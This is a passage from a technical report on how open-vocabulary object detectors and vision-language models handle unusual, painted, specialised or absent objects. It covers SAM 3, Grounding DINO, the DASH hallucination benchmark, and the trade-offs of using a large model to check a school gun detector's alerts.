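Broad training seems to help most when the object is familiar and only its form is strange. The COCO-O test set shows COCO's classes in sketches, cartoons, paintings and other unusual styles. SAM 3 has an mAP of 56.4 on COCO and 55.7 on COCO-O, while a small version of Grounding DINO falls from 45.7 to 35.3. The two test sets may not be equally hard, because OWLv2 does better on COCO-O (42.4) than on COCO (38.2). Still, SAM 3 scores at least 13 points higher on COCO-O than either of the other models.

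An older test of image classifiers had similar results. Borji (2023), in *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)*, collected 8,060 images in 36 categories, deliberately favouring odd examples such as people made of wire or matches. The best of ten classifiers was right on about 60% of the images in the categories it could name, while the best classifiers at the time scored 91% on ImageNet. That classifier was trained on billions of social media photographs and their hashtags, and it beat the next best of the ten by about 20 percentage points. But Swin Transformer, a newer design that Borji tested separately, reached 58.2%, so the hashtagged photographs may not explain the whole lead.

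### Objects painted onto road scenes

A driving system needs to detect obstacles that nobody has named in advance. Mütze and colleagues tested whether a detector given a vague prompt such as "object" could find them. They started with LostAndFound, a collection of street photographs with toys and other small objects placed on the road, and chose 179 images with one labelled object of at least 3,000 pixels. They then used an image generator to replace each object with something strange, prompting it with up to four random dictionary words plus "hybrid". They did this 20 times per image and removed failed attempts by hand, which left 3,539 altered images.

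Grounding DINO's average precision fell from 54.9% on the real objects to 19.8% on the painted ones. Most of this drop probably comes from how closely the boxes fit. The figure averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. At a threshold of 0.5, the area under the precision-recall curve was almost the same for real objects (0.652) and painted ones (0.659). When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.1, the area was larger for the painted objects (0.806) than for the real ones (0.679). The detector was evidently drawing boxes near the painted objects that did not match the reference boxes closely. Some reference boxes may have been too large, because the generator did not always fill the space it was given.

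The share of missed objects also changed little. With a score threshold of 0.1, Grounding DINO missed 14% of the real objects and 16% of the painted ones. A Faster R-CNN trained on COCO missed 79% of the real objects, so broad training greatly reduced misses. Grounding DINO also produced more false positives, about 10 per real image compared with 4 for Faster R-CNN. Some of these were probably real things, because "object" also describes a parked car or a road sign.

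The wording of the prompt mattered more than whether the object was real. The table shows how many of the 179 real objects each detector missed.

| Prompt | Grounding DINO | YOLO-World |
|---|---|---|
| object | 25 | 157 |
| object . animal . person | 12 | 95 |
| object on the street | 17 | 46 |
| obstacle on the street | 61 | 170 |
| something on the street | 79 | 139 |

These phrases mean nearly the same thing to a person, but "object" works fairly well with Grounding DINO and very badly with YOLO-World. A company that changes detectors would therefore have to retest its prompts and choose a new threshold.

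An object's position also affected whether detectors missed it. Mütze and colleagues painted objects at random places on the road in 2,000 copies of each of several scenes. The misses clustered in patches, which moved when the scene, prompt or detector changed. The clusters also appeared when every painted object was a robot, so differences between kinds of object can't explain them. The image generator may be part of the cause, if it paints less convincing robots in some places than in others.

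As with the pasted elephant of 2018, the detector might have reacted to the edges of the altered area. In a small check with the prompt "object on the street", Grounding DINO found 175 of 179 plain white ovals placed on the road, which shows that a sharp outline can be enough. But altered pixels alone rarely produced a box. The detector found only 1 of 16 patches of copied road surface, and none of 21 places where the generator had removed an object without adding a new one.

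### Specialised images, before and after ten examples

Web photographs contain many dogs but few X-rays. In *Roboflow100-VL*, Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 100 image collections with 564 classes that are uncommon on the web. The collections include aerial, medical and industrial images, and many of the class names are unclear on their own. For example, "DIP" is an acronym, and "block" refers to a volleyball move.

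The researchers first gave each detector only the class names, then about ten labelled examples per class. Grounding DINO, SAM 3 and YOLOv8 were trained further on the examples, while Gemini 2.5 Pro received them in its prompt. The SAM 3 figures come from Carion and colleagues, who ran the same test.

| Detector | mAP with names only | mAP with ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 15.7 | 33.3 |
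| Grounding DINO, medical images only | 2.1 | 17.9 |
| Grounding DINO, industrial images only | 10.3 | 37.5 |
| SAM 3 | 15.2 | 36.5 |
| YOLOv8, best version | cannot use names | 23.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | 9.2 |

SAM 3 was trained on 4 million phrases, but it did no better than Grounding DINO when both were given only the objects' names. This is partly because a name such as "DIP" does not describe what the object looks like. Ten examples more than doubled both detectors' scores, while YOLOv8 learned much less from the same examples. Broad training therefore made new objects easier to learn, even when the detectors could not recognise them by name.

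Detectors trained on ten examples per class still fell far short of small YOLO detectors trained on the full collections, which scored between 55 and 57. In a public competition on 20 of the collections, however, the winning team reached 50.1 with ten examples per class, compared with 33.3 for Grounding DINO, so better training methods can close much of the gap.

Gemini's low scores may have another cause. Robicheaux and colleagues suggest that general vision-language models do badly partly because they don't report a confidence score for each box, which mAP uses to rank boxes. Without confidence scores, users also can't raise a threshold to remove doubtful boxes. Published results for Gemini vary. Another table in the same paper gives 5.6 with names only, and Carion and colleagues give 11.6. The model dates from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

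### How SAM 3 separates "whether" from "where"

SAM 3 addresses the problem of prompts for absent objects directly. To decide whether a photograph contains a certain thing, a model benefits from the whole scene. To draw a box, it needs the details around one spot. Carion and colleagues argue that making each candidate box do both jobs creates a conflict, so they gave the first job to a separate part of the network, called the presence head. The final score is

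score = chance that the object is in the image × chance that this box matches, if it is

Suppose the user enters "gun" and the image shows a hand holding a crisp packet. The packet's outline fits well enough for a match score of 0.95, but the presence head gives the whole image 0.3. The final score is 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.29, below the threshold of 0.5 that Carion and colleagues use. If the presence head gave 0.9, the final score would be 0.86 and the detector would wrongly report a gun.

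Every box in the image shares the presence score, so one wrong score can remove them all. If a real gun is tiny and the presence head gives 0.4, no box can score above 0.4. Objects in unlikely places could be missed in the same way, because the presence head uses the surroundings.

Carion and colleagues measured the effect of the presence head with a score that combines two results. The first is the F1 score for locating objects that are present, which balances precision and recall. The second is the correlation between the model's yes-or-no answers and the truth, where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The combined score is the product of the two, multiplied by 100. With the presence head, the correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.82 and F1 fell from 65.4% to 63.4%, so the combined score rose slightly, from 50.7 to 52.2.

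Changing the training data had a much larger effect. The researchers added "hard negatives", phrases naming absent objects that an earlier version of the model had wrongly detected. In a separate set of training runs, adding 30 per image raised the correlation from 0.44 to 0.68 and the combined score from 28.3 to 43.0. With five per image, the combined score reached 39.4. F1 barely changed, so almost all the improvement came from rejecting absent objects. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' experiments on look-alikes.

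On its makers' own benchmark, the full SAM 3 model scored 54.1, compared with 24.6 for the best version of OWLv2 and 72.8 for people. The makers collected the training and test images in similar ways, which probably favours SAM 3. They list weaknesses, including aircraft types, medical terms and thermal images.

A user can correct SAM 3 by drawing a box around a mistaken detection and marking it as a negative example. The model then also suppresses similar objects in the image. In simulations, three corrections, each marking a missed object or a mistake, raised the combined score by 21.6 points over a text prompt alone, and the benefit levelled off after four corrections. *T-Rex-Omni* also uses pictures as negative examples, for things that are hard to exclude in words.

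### Searching for pictures that fool a model

Vision-language models also report objects that aren't in the image. *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2023) found this error in all ten models it tested. By 2025 many models did well on POPE, the standard test based on COCO. In *DASH* (2025), Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein suspected that POPE's 80 classes were too few to expose the remaining errors, so they searched about five billion web images.

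For each of 380 objects, such as "leopard", a language model wrote 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. In one version of the method, an image generator turned each description into a picture and adjusted the picture to make this sum as small as possible:

−ln(chance that the model answers "yes") − ln(1 − detector's score for the object)

A picture with a leopard in it might get a "yes" probability of 0.99 from the model and a score of 0.90 from the detector, for a total of 0.01 + 2.30 = 2.31. If a picture has no leopard but still gets a "yes" probability of 0.90, and its detector score is 0.05, the total is 0.11 + 0.05 = 0.16. The search favours lower totals, so it moves towards pictures that fool the model but not the detector, OWLv2.

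The researchers then searched the web for real images similar to each generated picture and kept those on which the model answered "yes" but OWLv2 scored the object below 0.1. They searched for more images like these to check that each error was part of a pattern. For three models, the two versions of the method found about 950,000 images in more than 19,000 groups. One model, PaliGemma, reported a leopard in pictures of beads, perhaps because "leopard beads" exist. Another, a version of LLaVA-NeXT, reported a dam in pictures of cartoon frogs, an error that would be hard to predict.

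People checked 10 images for each object and found that 5.2% of the images contained the object and 7.8% were unclear. For comparison, 25.5% of the PaliGemma reports counted as false on POPE were correct. But like the earlier collections of misleading photographs, the 950,000 images do not give an error rate.

Many of the images also fooled other models. On average, 60% misled one model from 2024 and 11% misled Llama 3.2-VL. A version of Qwen2-VL with 72 billion parameters in its language network was fooled by 18%, only slightly fewer than the 19% that fooled a version with 7 billion.

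Augustin and colleagues built a new test, DASH-B, from images that had fooled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL, and had two people confirm that the object was absent. The table shows how often four other models correctly answered "no".

| Model | POPE | DASH-B |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 (3B) | 97.3% | 40.9% |
| Ovis2 (8B) | 94.9% | 44.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 95.8% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.7% of valid answers | 76.7% |

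Training PaliGemma on the images DASH had found raised its accuracy on DASH-B from 56.4% to 68.0%. Its accuracy on POPE fell from 87.2% to 86.4%, and its image captions became a little worse.

These models are no longer the newest. Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025), in *What's in Common?*, report that most of the leading models they tested coped with naming the objects in a single picture. The models had much more trouble comparing several scenes, and they were more likely to report an object that wasn't there when similar objects were in view.

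### Judging real size

Training on text can give a model information that older detectors lacked, such as the typical height of a car (about 1.5 m) or a mug (about 10 cm). *UniMetric* (2026) uses this information to find the true scale of a scene. It marks an object in the image and prompts a vision-language model for a likely range of heights, based on the kind of object rather than its size in pixels. It then combines the ranges for several objects, since one scale has to fit them all.

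Comparing the sizes of nearby objects could reveal that a car on a desk is a toy. A 1:64 toy car is about 2.3 cm tall, so a mug beside it is about 4.3 times as tall. If the model takes the toy for a real car 1.5 m tall, the mug would have to be 6.4 m tall, which conflicts with the usual size of a mug. With no mug or other familiar object in view, nothing would reveal the mistake.

Vision-language models do not necessarily use information about scale well. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (2026) tested them on questions about moving objects in videos. Each question included a real measurement, such as the diameter of a ball, to supply the missing scale. The models were most accurate when the objects were their usual size. Two of them answered most questions correctly when the answer was a ratio without units, so their difficulty was with real-world size rather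 than physics. A toy car is unusually small for its shape, so it may be hard for these models to handle. A search found no published test of how well current models tell toys from real objects.

### A large model as a second opinion

Large models are better at recognising unusual objects, so a company might use one to check a small detector's alerts before anyone sees them. The closest evidence comes from Meta's labelling of SAM 3's training images. Carion and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.2, a vision-language model, on people's decisions to accept or reject SAM 3's output. Using one of these "verifiers" in place of the presence head's output raised the combined score from 54.0 to 61.2. Adding a second verifier, which removed badly drawn outlines, raised it to 62.3. Together they closed almost half of the gap between SAM 3 and people.

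The verifiers also reduced the human work on each image-phrase pair from 50 seconds, when people did all the checking and correction, to 23 seconds. If the object was absent, the time fell from 30 seconds to 6. These savings were in labelling, where a delay harms nobody, and the verifiers had millions of human decisions to learn from.

Suppose a checker for a school gun detector rejects 90% of false alerts and accepts 95% of real ones. At the earlier example's threshold of 0.70, the detector produced 3,470 false alerts a year and caught 8 guns out of 10. Adding the checker would reduce the false alerts to 347 and catch an average of 7.6 guns. At two minutes per alert, reviewing false alerts would take about 12 hours a year instead of 116. Raising the threshold to 0.90 instead of adding a checker left 700 false alerts and caught only 5 guns. If the checker takes five seconds, it delays every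 real alert by five seconds.

The 90% is a guess, and the true rate may be lower, because every false alert is a picture that has already fooled one model, and DASH found that such pictures often fool others. If the checker rejected only 76.7% of false alerts, which is GPT-4o-mini's rate on DASH-B, about 810 would remain.

The wording of the question affects the result too. Augustin and colleagues took images on which PaliGemma had wrongly answered "yes" to "Can you see a [named object] in this image?" and reworded the question in 11 ways. PaliGemma still answered "yes" 72% of the time on average, but only 31% when the question resembled one from its training. The two LLaVA-NeXT models were affected less, still answering "yes" 82% and 79% of the time on average. A company would have to test its exact question on its own false alerts and on pictures of real guns.

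A moving car has less time for a second check. At 50 km/h it travels 28 m in two seconds, so it would have to start braking before a two-second check had finished. SAM 3 is much faster, taking 30 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia H200, a powerful data-centre processor. When it follows objects in video, it can also wait about half a second and drop any object that it fails to detect in at least half of the frames. This removes brief errors, but it may not remove a misidentified crisp packet that a student holds for much longer.

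If the large model only checks alerts, it cannot find a gun that the small detector missed. To do that, it would have to examine the video itself. If SAM 3 processed one image per second from each of Baltimore County's 9,500 school cameras, at 30 milliseconds per image, the district would need 285 of these processors running continuously. SAM 3 could still miss a gun that was visible only briefly between images.
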